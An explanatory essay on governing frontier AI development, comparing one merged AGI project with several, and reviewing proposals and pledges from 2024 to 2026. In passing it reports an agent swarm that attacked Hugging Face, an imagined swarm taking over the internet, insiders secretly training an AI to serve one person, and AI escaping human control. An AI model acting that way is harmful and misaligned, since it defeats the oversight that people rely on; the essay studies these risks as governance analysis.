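In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) raises a milder version of the worry about today's AI companies. He takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on frontier AI. He wants a shared research organisation with enough resources to compete with them. This would give outsiders more influence, but it would also add another group whose judgement could fail.

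Cotton-Barratt thinks even three projects would be much better than one. They would have to compete for customers, which would give other people access to strong AI and some bargaining power. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it, though the projects could also collude.

More projects also mean more chances of an accident, so the choice depends on how likely a single owner is to abuse its power. If each project has a 5% chance of making a disastrous mistake, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of three independent projects makes one is about 14%. Suppose three projects also have a 5% chance of ending in tyranny despite checking each other. If tyranny is as bad as the accident and the two risks are independent, a single project is safer only if its own chance of ending in tyranny is below about 14%. That threshold would be lower if the three projects shared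 the same mistakes and higher if they colluded.

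## Merging development into one project

A centralised project is a single AGI project, national or international, that replaces several competing ones. It is both one group and a collective effort. After the merger, one organisation decides what to build and whether it is safe, so the project has the dangers of a sole owner. But no organisation can create it alone. Companies have to give up their staff and computers, a legislature has to fund it, and, if it is international, several governments have to agree on who controls it.

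Merging is the hard case in the dispute between one group and many. A merger ends the race among the developers that join, but it also ends the checks they put on each other, and by itself it doesn't restrain developers who stay outside. However, parties whose consent the merger needs can demand limits on the merged project's power in return, which nobody could demand of a company that simply got to AGI first.

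### Calls for a national project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, took up the idea in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs, to race to AGI and acquire it. According to the news site MeriTalk, the report described AGI as matching or beating people in every cognitive domain. The commission wanted the programme to speed up development. A national programme can ease a race between companies, but it can also speed up one between countries.

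Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted such a programme in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that once AGI was close, the US government would be "at the helm" and the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, gives his date as 2027–28 and compares the arrangement to the government's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises him for hardly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about working with other countries. It draws on research into why great powers fail to deal with threats to all of humanity, and warns that putting national security first, as he does, is the most dangerous way to think about such threats.

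The calls of 2026 were more about who should profit from AI and who should control it. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026), a public fund would hold the shares, first paying dividends to Americans and later helping to fund health care, education and housing. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) adds that the government would get board seats and the power to block decisions. It calls the proposal Sanders's worst idea ever, and argues that contributing to the culture AI learns from doesn't make the public the owner of AI.

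President Trump said that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* cites a report that American officials had held early talks with AI companies about handing over shares voluntarily. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) says OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5% stake. Kalash thinks governments in most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies outright. But he believes nationalisation usually begins with stakes, subsidies and government contracts, and that by this standard it has already begun.

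Public ownership is different from a merger, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could each be half publicly owned and still compete, but it could weaken the race between them. A fund that owns half of each company earns the same whichever one wins, so it has no financial reason to hurry any of them. If it could also block their decisions, it could slow all three at once. A government that wanted slower development could then get much of what a merger would give it. Managers with shares in only one company would still want to win, and so would developers in other countries.

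The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further than Sanders. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and then *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he argued that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies and pay their owners nothing. The Act gives the government strong powers, but they fall well short of ownership. According to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), the government can make companies disclose what their technology can do and fill government orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices.

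The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control and points out that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for it. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would rather see the state as a referee than as the main player. Khanna's objection is the better one for safety, because a government that owned the only AGI project would have to judge the safety of its own work.

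The American government has not come close to merging AI development into one project. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). At its first meeting the group commissioned a report on AI risks and asked one of its leaders to set up a way of reporting incidents, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

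### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Supporters of a national project often compare AI to the atomic bomb. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such comparisons are misdirecting American policy.

One difference she describes is how the harm comes about. An American president can launch nuclear weapons alone and kill millions of people within the hour. The head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model doesn't harm anyone directly, but many people can then use it for attacks. Nuclear policy has no equivalent of releasing a powerful technology for the public to use and improve. A project modeled on the Manhattan Project would be designed for secrecy, but most of the benefit of AI, and much of the danger, comes from letting people use it.

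Gibbons does find the comparison helpful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and some other nuclear countries require more than one person to approve a launch. Merging the AI companies wouldn't solve this problem, because it would replace several chief executives with one director or the president.

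The Manhattan Project is also a poor model of democratic control. As Bostrom notes, only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Vice President Harry Truman didn't find out until Franklin Roosevelt died.

### Racing at home and with China

"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?", which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson published with Forethought in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, examines these trade-offs in detail. It compares how one project and several would affect racing within the West, racing between the United States and China, theft, and the concentration of power.

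A merger would end the race between American companies, but teams inside one project could still race each other, and regulation could reduce racing without a merger. A merger would also remove some of the reasons competition gives companies to be careful, such as the need to win customers' trust. The benefit of merging therefore depends on how badly separate companies would behave under realistic rules. As of late 2026, the case for keeping companies separate is weaker than Hadshar and Davidson hoped, because the Super Intelligence Force has no power to compel anyone.

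The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A single project could pool the companies' computers and so reach AGI sooner. This might make the race less dangerous, because a country with a bigger lead can stop for longer without being overtaken when its systems become dangerous.

Pooling computing power could save a good deal of time at first. If three equal companies merged, the project would have three times as much computing power as each had before. A company on its own would need about 14 months to triple its computing power at the rate Epoch AI reports for new capacity, which doubles every nine months. But a merger provides this gain only once, and tripling computing power doesn't triple the speed of research.

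Hadshar and Davidson list several things that could use up the gain. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Some invented numbers show how easily the result can change sign:

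| | Months until the US has AGI | Months until China has AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American companies | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| One project, and China doesn't react | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| One project, with 3 months lost to bureaucracy, and China speeds up by 6 months | 21 | 24 | 3 |

The case for merging depends on how much time it saves after accounting for the delays it causes, and how much China speeds up in response. China's shortage of advanced chips limits how much it can speed up, which favours merging.

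Even a longer lead reduces the danger only if the project uses it to slow down. If politicians have told voters that the merger is necessary to beat China, they will find it hard to explain a six-month pause shortly before the project reaches its goal. The commission described its proposed programme as "dedicated to racing", so the programme would face this problem from the start.

### Theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters doesn't have to repeat the research behind it. Merging development into one project would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. The merged project would also have more money than any one company and would probably have access to the government's best protection.

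Some evidence suggests that today's companies aren't secure enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up and protect such a project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. This is a strong claim, and outsiders can't check it. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. The suspect is a Saudi national, so China may not be the only country to worry about.

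But a merged project would also be a more valuable target than any of the separate companies, so foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10% chance per year of having its best model stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is then about 27%. A merger would reduce the risk of theft only if the merged project's own chance stayed below 27% despite the extra attention. A very large project might also be harder to protect than several small ones, because it would have more employees and buildings.

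The government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they say they aren't security experts. If they are right, a merger would add little security. They also think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying and would want the merged project's model more than anyone else. A merger might therefore keep dangerous models away from criminals without doing much to protect the American lead.

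### Power

A single project would have more computers and staff than any of the companies it replaced, and no domestic competitors. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems. Competing companies release new models quickly and cut prices, whereas a project without rivals could keep its strongest AI for itself. If that AI could run companies or armies, everyone else would become weaker relative to the project.

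Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to work closely with the government, because one project would be dealing with one president. They worry about a coup, since someone inside the project could secretly train its AI to serve one person, and few outsiders would have the skill to discover it. With several projects, a plotter would have to worry that a rival's AI was just as strong.

A careful design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media. But a government can change these policies, whereas a company that has to sell good products to survive needs no rule to make it do so. Hadshar and Davidson hadn't seen a plan they thought would keep working once the project became very powerful. The size of the danger also depends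 on what would happen without a merger, since one company might pull far ahead of the others anyway.

### Is a national merger a good idea?

Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of merging very unclear. They tentatively think it is probably harmful, because it would concentrate power greatly and the benefits wouldn't make up for this. They expect China to react strongly enough to cancel most of the gain in the international race, and they think regulation can handle the worst of the domestic race.

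They say openly how they could be wrong:

- Only a single project might be able to protect its models well enough.
- Regulation might fail to restrain separate companies.
- China might not be able to speed up much, perhaps because it lacks chips.
- Someone might design a single project that really does share its AI and resist a coup.
- The chance that AI escapes human control, or that many people get catastrophic weapons, might be so high that it outweighs the danger of tyranny.
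- The versions of a single project that politicians would accept might be better than the available versions of several.

The fifth point probably explains much of the disagreement about merging. Suppose a merger would halve the risk of losing control of AI but add 10 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10% would oppose the merger, because it would reduce that risk by only 5 points. Someone who puts it at 40% would support the merger, because the reduction would be 20 points. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Yudkowsky puts it far higher, so he could accept everything they say about tyranny and still reach a different conclusion.

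They consider the quality of a project more important than the number of projects. A single project could limit itself to training and testing basic models, then give several private companies access to models nearly as good as the best. Several projects could each be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both arrangements put one step under common control and leave the rest to competition. Both also need a competent government, so a country that would run a single project badly would probably also regulate several badly.

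### Is centralisation inevitable?

Some people argue that AGI development will end up in one project whatever anyone does, so it is better to design a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson don't agree that a merger is coming, but they agree that if it is, people should work on a good version early.

Hadshar and Davidson address three reasons for expecting a single project. They argue that economies of scale lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. A developer whose AI improves itself could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but the government could prevent this by monitoring how the developer trains and uses its models, and by making it sell others cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. On national security, they accept that the government will want to be heavily involved, but say it can do this by hiring contractors or forming partnerships with companies.

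The American arms industry is good evidence for their last point. Private companies such as Lockheed Martin build most advanced American weapons. The government rarely owns shares in these companies, but Bostrom explains that it still controls them closely because it is their main customer, decides who gets security clearances and places its own staff in their factories. But if AGI could design its own successors, which no weapon has been able to do, the government might want more control than a contract gives it.

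Claiming that a merger is inevitable can also help bring it about. If every company expects a government takeover, none has much reason to resist one, and people who would have worked on rules for separate companies will design the merger instead. Little has happened so far to support the claim. Two years after the commission's recommendation, the American government had discussed buying shares and set up a task force, and the companies were still competing.

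### An international project

A national project leaves one country in control. Will MacAskill describes an unusually detailed international alternative in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He modelled it on Intelsat, an organisation of governments that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat had its headquarters in Washington, and its members were shareholders whose votes depended on their investment and their use of the network. The United States dominated it at first, and other countries gained influence over time.

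MacAskill's founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, but invites it to invest later, along with China, the European Union and any company worth more than $1 trillion. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Equity determines votes, though companies would get profits without votes:

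| Who holds it | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half of it shared equally and half by population | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could block a major decision. Together, the nine hold 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds, so they could pass one without anyone else's votes.

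The draft treaty in the appendix is weaker on this point because it requires two-thirds of the votes but not the separate agreement of the founders. The United States could therefore win a major vote with support from the other investors even if all eight of its founding partners objected. This may be an oversight, but it would matter a great deal to Germany or Japan.

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, over 3,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3, unless the project approved. They would also have to let inspectors verify that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Countries outside would get a share of the profits and access to some models if they kept to the same limit and didn't attack members. Those that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI. The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one due by 2045 or five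 years after AGI, whichever came first.

To stop the United States from taking over, MacAskill proposes splitting the encrypted parameters among the founding countries and placing half the computers outside American territory. The leaders of every founding country would also have switches that could shut down the data centres. He admits the United States might refuse this, and mentions a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips.

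MacAskill thinks that the United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips by joining, even though it already has the leading companies. Other countries could also pressure it to join. The Netherlands, for instance, could withhold the machines that chip factories need to print the finest circuits. He accepts that such threats seem unlikely now, but expects countries to act differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power if left out. They would not be asking for very much, since the United States would keep a majority of the votes. Forethought describes the proposal as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States.

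That bargain makes the project easier to agree on but a weaker safeguard. The other founders could stop a dangerous deployment, but they couldn't choose the project's director or its budget. MacAskill worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and he has become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself fairly slowly and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to solve alignment.

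Intelsat also differs from an AGI project in that its rivals did not endanger its members. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched satellites of their own. A rival AGI project might endanger everybody, so a joint project needs far more control over outsiders than Intelsat had.

That control was central to an earlier proposal. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else but still allow narrower AI systems. The proposal described the consortium's design but left open how to persuade countries to accept the ban. MacAskill instead accepted American dominance in the hope that his plan might be politically possible.

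### Spreading ownership instead

Bostrom prefers to leave AGI with companies and let the whole world invest in them, a model he calls "open global investment". Governments would regulate the companies, promise not to seize them, and encourage even rival countries to buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The model works with one AGI company or several, and Bostrom takes no position on which is better. He considers the present industry a rough version of the model, and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in 2026 brought the industry closer to it.

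He compares it with three kinds of merged project:

| Model | Owner | Who builds AGI | A difficulty that Bostrom sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | A national project | Excludes nearly everyone outside that country |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Several governments | An international staff | Hard to protect from spies |
| Intelsat | Member governments, by investment | Hired companies | Needs a treaty and a lot of public money |
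| Open global investment | Investors around the world | Existing AI companies | The host government may seize the company or restrict its exports |

Investment can begin at once, because the law on companies and shares already exists, while a treaty may take years. It could also reduce hostility. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American AGI company would lose less if China lost the race, much as a windfall clause would soften the loss through donations from the winner. Bostrom doesn't expect such a stake to make China give up its own projects, but thinks China might hurry slightly less.

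Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than nationalisation. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned equal shares of a nationalised project and everyone else owned none, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

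But owning shares doesn't always bring control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares have one vote each and founders' shares may have 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread too. But founders who want to keep control have little reason to agree, and unless they do, the model spreads the money from AGI much more widely than the power over it.

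To discourage the American government from seizing the company, Bostrom would put some data centres abroad and give important people in many countries a financial stake in its independence. Several countries could also hold keys to the computers, which would stop unless enough of those countries kept sending a signal. These measures would give the company many of the mechanisms of MacAskill's project without a treaty. As Bostrom acknowledges, none of the four models prevents outsiders from building AGI on their own, so any of them would need further agreements to stop outsiders from doing so.

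### The alchemists

All these plans assume that somebody in the project would know how to make AGI safe. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny this in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than a single alchemist can. If nobody understands alignment, a plan that all the experts agree on will still fail.

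Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that such an institute would hold back. Its leaders would have to refuse thousands of research proposals, probably for decades, while scientists promised them a cure for cancer. They compare this to the Challenger space shuttle, which NASA launched after three delays, and to Chernobyl, where operators had tried the fatal safety test three times before. They half-jokingly conclude that people can bear to postpone something only three times. Two disasters can't establish that rule, since people rarely write about the tests that engineers sensibly called off. But both organisations were under real pressure to proceed, even though neither had a competitor about to overtake it.

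The best reply is that a joint project with a monopoly could pause for a year and lose only that time, whereas a company that pauses in today's race may lose its place to somebody less careful. MacAskill considers this "breathing space" one of the main reasons for having an international project, and thinks that pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He expects far more safety research to be possible once AI systems can do it. If those systems are only about as capable as people, he thinks the project could control them, or even pay them, without having aligned them perfectly.

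Waiting also helped with turning lead into gold. Physicists at CERN, itself an international collaboration, have done it in invisibly small amounts, but only because other people had spent centuries working out chemistry and nuclear physics. Extra time by itself would not have helped the alchemists. A few months would be far too little if alignment needs a discovery of that size, but might make a real difference if it mainly needs more careful testing and a lot of extra labour.

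Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to waiting. They say that a joint project would need a ban on AGI everywhere else to have enough time, and they would like the ban without the project. They disagree with MacAskill partly about whether an organisation whose purpose is to build AGI can be the one to decide not to. His voting rules only partly address this. Four founders could prevent the project from deploying a model, because that counts as a major decision. Training a more powerful model isn't on his list of major decisions, although the project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. If the policy allowed the training and the Americans wanted to go ahead, a worried founder's last resort would be the switch that turns off the computers.

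## Agreements between separate developers

Developers can also stay separate and promise to behave carefully. OpenAI made a one-sided promise in its 2018 Charter. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

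Such a promise would make a race much safer if rivals could rely on it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that is happy to help the winner has near-zero enmity, so it has no reason to skip precautions to overtake the leader. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause for roughly this purpose, listing it with the company's cap on shareholder returns as a way to get its incentives right. OpenAI has since abolished the cap.

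But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival cares enough about safety and how likely it is to succeed. The clause also depends on one project being visibly ahead, which is rarely true when three companies take turns in the lead. OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever used the clause. The Charter on its website still contained it in June 2026, but the new principles OpenAI published in April don't mention it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. A rival would therefore be unwise to rely on the clause, even though it remains in the Charter.

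### What rivals have to settle

A dependable agreement has to settle what it limits, how to measure that, who checks, what happens to a developer that breaks it, and who stays outside it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers four versions of one scheme, in which developers stop some of their work when tests find dangerous capabilities and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The versions differ in what makes developers comply:

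- public pressure alone
- an agreement among the developers
- a single auditor for several developers, who all pause if any of their models fails
- a law that requires both the tests and the pause

A shared auditor, as in the paper's scheme, can assure each developer that the others have passed the same tests, whereas a developer that hires its own auditor learns nothing about its rivals. But if a shared auditor overlooks a fault, it does so for every developer.

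Deciding what to limit is harder. An agreement could cap the computation that goes into a model, the model's abilities or the use of AI in research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats these options as imperfect stand-ins for risk and prefers to limit the risk itself, as estimated by independent assessors. In its example, a company must keep existential risk below 1% per month. That limit allows a risk of about 11% over a year, and three companies at the limit would together run a risk of about 30% a year if their risks were independent. AI Futures Project admits that such a rule would take more preparation and might be hard to carry out competently. Nobody today can measure the risk from a model to within one percentage point, so the rule would depend heavily on the assessors' judgment.

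### The July statement and Amodei's first essay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

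The statement is not binding, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it calls for the ability to brake, not for a pause. The signatories didn't agree on much beyond that. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. He also valued the statement for making it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This is probably its main achievement, because in Askell and colleagues' analysis, cooperation depends on how likely each developer thinks the others are to cooperate.

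Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He argued that AI was now speeding up AI research, and he feared that a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

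He proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI then did the same. Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call for pacing, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither endorsed the whole plan.

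### A draft for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists its five parts:

- Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine models and can block their release or further training.
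- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, as some supervisors do in banks.
- A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A company that reaches a capability threshold can't continue without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth part is the most unusual. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if the research itself took no time, a 60-day wait would let only about six generations of models a year help build their successors, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule would forbid Yudkowsky's old scenario, in which an AI improves itself in rounds that may last a day or less.

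But a waiting period doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and an older model can continue the research while the new one waits. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waits "too fast" and thought AI progress could still accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A company might also split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counts as significant. To prevent this, auditors would have to know when a company was using AI for AI research and how strong that AI was.

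Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of these rules. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model to make future ones more capable, though it may use it for safety work. A 14-day wait still allows up to 26 generations a year, far more than any developer produces now. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

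Anthropic's most demanding step was to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that, unlike the summer's pauses, this one did not follow an accident. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a sacrifice. Outsiders can't easily check this, so a company that wants credit for restraint needs someone independent to confirm that it was ready to start training.

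Amodei hopes that such steps will start what he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators fits this pattern. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that the effect exists, but objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence.

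Mowshowitz supports most of the draft, but doubts that the risk assessments would be hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, object more broadly that scientists can't yet reliably judge a model's future dangers, so a regulator who approves models one at a time might approve companies that continue dangerously. This is a serious problem for any rule based on testing. A regulator could respond by refusing permission whenever the evidence is unclear, but that would come close to the pause Amodei rejects.

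Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive rules.

### The standards body and the White House accord

The leading companies have tried to organise some of this themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. The industry would pay for most of it, because the testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

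Hassabis modelled the proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, but only because American law requires most of them to join. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked a test result could leave the AI body. The three companies had agreed to work on the idea, but they don't appear to have opened anything by December.

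On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside
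- a committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised to meet and set common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Auditors have to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" but not whether they are strong enough, so a developer with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

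Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord's promises could therefore become the basis for a law, but limits and penalties would have to be added.

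### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators has produced the most visible result so far. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

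Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In an early test of this arrangement, Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's November assessment, and the public learned that material was missing but not what it contained.

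CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the bottom tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing something useful but haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

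Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it wants evaluators who have the necessary expertise, are financially and operationally independent, have enough access and are free to publish. METR comes fairly close to meeting these criteria, but it is at Anthropic by the company's invitation, whereas a bank supervisor answers to a government that can fine the bank. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise, it could tell the public, which would certainly hurt the company, but it couldn't stop a training run.

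### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Evaluators need a common rule to check, and OpenAI's November proposal addresses that need. It suggested evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. It also suggested a series of capability thresholds that developers would pass only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. The first threshold should depend mainly on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because stronger models have become harder to monitor.

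OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity barely distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, so it would be a poor trigger for a limit by itself, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. A limit that relied too heavily on perplexity would also encourage developers to seek gains from later training, which hardly changes the score.

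The proposal doesn't set a figure for the first threshold, say who would check compliance or include a penalty. It doesn't oblige even OpenAI to stop at any particular point. By December, its main practical results were the published data and Microsoft's comparable score for one model. Amodei's draft law also relies on capability thresholds, and he praised OpenAI's measure, so OpenAI and Anthropic at least agree on the kind of limit they want.

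Set against the list of what an agreement has to settle, the steps compare as follows:

| Step | What it limits | How people measure it | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | OpenAI's competition with one rival near AGI | The rival's chance of success | OpenAI | Loss of reputation |
| July statement | Nothing yet | Not settled | Not settled | None |
| Standards body | Release of the strongest models, on Hassabis's plan | Common tests | The body | Not settled |
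| White House accord | Whatever each company's own controls cover | Each company's own standards | Its own staff, board and outside auditor | Loss of reputation |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Nothing new | Anthropic's existing promises | METR | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Capability without safeguards | Perplexity and other tests | Not settled | Not settled |
| Amodei's draft law | Training, internal use and release | Risk assessments, tests and thresholds | Government or licensed testers | A blocked model |

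Only the draft law has a definite entry in every column, and nobody has yet turned it into a bill. The voluntary steps would be more effective if combined. If the companies agreed on a threshold, METR could verify that Anthropic had stopped at it, and OpenAI's thresholds would mean more if an organization like METR could verify them at every company. For now the steps belong to different arrangements, and a rival that ignores them loses only some goodwill.

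### Antitrust and the charge of a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release better models more slowly could look like one. Safety is a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding among its members because low prices would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

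Congress could grant an exemption from antitrust law, which it has relaxed before. Since 1984, companies that register a joint research venture have faced smaller damages if they lose an antitrust case. Shared safety tests and incident reports are also easy to defend, since they take nothing away from customers. An exemption that let companies agree on release dates or the pace of research would be much riskier, because outsiders would struggle to tell a pause for safety from one meant to keep prices high. Congress could require a regulator to approve each agreement, but then the exemption would be of little use under a government that opposed slowing down.

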